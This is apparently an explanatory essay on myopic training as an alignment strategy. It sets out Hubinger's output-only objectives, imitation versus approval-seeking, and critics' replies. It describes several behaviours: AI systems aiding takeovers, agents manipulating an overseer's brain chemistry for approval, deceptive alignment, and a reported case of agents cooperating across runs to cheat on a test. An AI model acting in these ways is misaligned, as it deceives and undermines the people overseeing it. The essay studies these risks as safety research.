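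An output-only objective does not need a sealed room, because nothing the agent could seize would change the score of its current output. Hubinger relies on this and cites a proof by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, that the general tendency to acquire resources disappears for goals about a history of actions and observations instead of states of the world. An imitator would not acquire more computing power to imitate better, because the action of acquiring it would itself be a poor imitation. The argument requires a stable boundary between the agent and the world. Hubinger calls this boundary robust if the agent keeps the same idea of what its actions and observations are, whatever true facts it learns.

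None of this stops an agent from helping someone else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems that want things like reward or deployment. Little would satisfy many of them, so other misaligned AI systems, or people trying to take power, could get their help by offering them what they want. An ambitious goal might also arise by chance in one copy and spread to others through shared memory. Carlsmith describes a scenario that he regards as highly speculative. In it, AI systems that have already taken over simulate short-sighted ones and make the simulated systems' immediate results depend on whether they support a takeover. A short-sighted system that thought it might be in such a simulation would have a reason to support a takeover.

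Cooperation between copies would make a takeover easier, but a per-episode agent has no reason of its own to help a copy whose reward is separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 report, published with the evaluation organisation METR, on OpenAI agents in separate runs that cooperated to cheat on a test. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. This leaves open whether the agents cared about anything beyond their own episodes, since they may have thought that their own runs were already lost or that they would share in the group's success.

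### Imitating or pleasing an overseer

If an overseer would take only safe actions, and a system's only goal is to do now what the overseer would do, then the system's actions will be safe as long as it predicts the overseer well. This argument requires the system's goal to be an output-only objective, because a system that imitates the overseer for a later benefit will stop when imitation no longer brings that benefit.

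Wanting the overseer's *approval* is different, although *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that it might produce very similar behaviour. Approval happens in the overseer after the action, so an absolutely myopic agent that wants as much of it as possible has an incentive to change the overseer's brain chemistry. This is the counterexample to absolute myopia, and the agent in it has no concern for the future.

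An overseer who heard about that plan beforehand would reject it. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore suggests *decoupling*, which means taking the approval from a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. This can't be done perfectly, because the overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and whatever they learn affects their state of mind to some extent. An overseer who learns less is harder to manipulate but a worse judge. One who rejects everything they can't assess will limit the agent to actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

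Another suggestion is to have the agent optimize the score it gets from a model of the overseer. If that model stays fixed, each output's score is set in advance, and the goal becomes output-only. The agent then has nothing to gain from influencing the real overseer. It can still find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly, which is a single-step hack. Someone also has to train the model.

OpenAI points out that a system may also seek its grader's approval to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. The argument against deceptive alignment has to account for such a system, which pleases the overseer only as long as doing so serves that other objective.

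Imitation seems the better basis for safety, but the argument for it depends on what the system imitates. A commenter on Hubinger's 2021 proposal thought that a system imitating human researchers should be at least as safe as those researchers if it does the work they would really do and imitates them correctly. HCH, Hubinger's example, fits the first condition poorly, since nobody works as a tree of copies consulting further copies.

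### Can a myopic system solve long-range problems?

Hubinger proposed systems that can do everything people want from advanced AI without ever having a reason to deceive. His critics doubted that a system could do both. They argued that some problems can only be solved by reasoning about distant consequences. For example, if either of two roads to a shop might be closed, a person who must get there needs a plan that responds to the closure. A project that runs for months has many such obstacles, possibly including people who want to stop it, and a system must account for all of them to complete the project reliably. Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's description of his view as a kind of conservation law. On this view, if a plan's distant effects are well chosen, something must have reasoned about them, and dividing the work among many short-sighted parts only moves that reasoning into the system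 as a whole.

Hubinger replied that he was proposing a single optimizer that tries to match HCH's answer by any reasoning that helps, including long-term planning. The recursion in HCH is in the objective, not in the model, so he wasn't proposing to assemble anything from short-sighted parts.

One critic objected that any imitation good enough to capture what makes the original useful will also reproduce its dangers. Hubinger accepted this, which is why he wanted to imitate something that doesn't deceive. He claimed only that myopia would keep the trained system from adding deception of its own.

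Another critic shared Ngo's doubt about the trained system's goals, and expected a system that can reason about distant outcomes to pursue some of them by default. The critic argued that even imitating well requires a system to manage its own thinking strategically, which is close to having other aims. Hubinger agreed that this might happen by default but denied that it had to. He distinguished whether a natural class of non-deceptive agents exists from how to train one, and thought the second question was much harder.

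Since he grants that the system must reason about the long range, that premise isn't enough to establish the critics' conclusion. They have to show that such reasoning comes with a preference about distant outcomes, either always or in nearly every system that training is likely to find. A program can predict a chess player's next move by working out the possible replies, with no preference about who wins, which suggests that the two don't always occur together. But this example is much weaker evidence about what training would produce in a system that plans months of work.

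Hubinger has more to show. His target must be both safe and powerful enough, and he thought HCH was probably too weak. He suggested replacing it with a stronger objective, such as finding the hypothesis that scores highest when its plausibility in advance, as judged by HCH, is multiplied by how well it predicts the data. He must also show that a goal about outputs alone is simple enough for training to find. He offered LCDT as evidence that such an agent is possible, but LCDT needs a definition of "agent", and he expected the eventual solution to look different. Someone must then train the system and confirm that it has this goal rather than another that produces the same answers.

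Yudkowsky's last objection was that real imitations are imperfect, and he expected their errors to become fatal once the imitations did vast amounts of work. He also thought that imitations accurate enough to avoid this would arrive years after somebody had built a dangerous system in an easier way. Hubinger considered this a fair objection to training a system until it behaves like a person and then scaling it up. But he said that he wanted a system whose goal is imitation, and that one that merely behaves like a person probably wouldn't be safe even to train.
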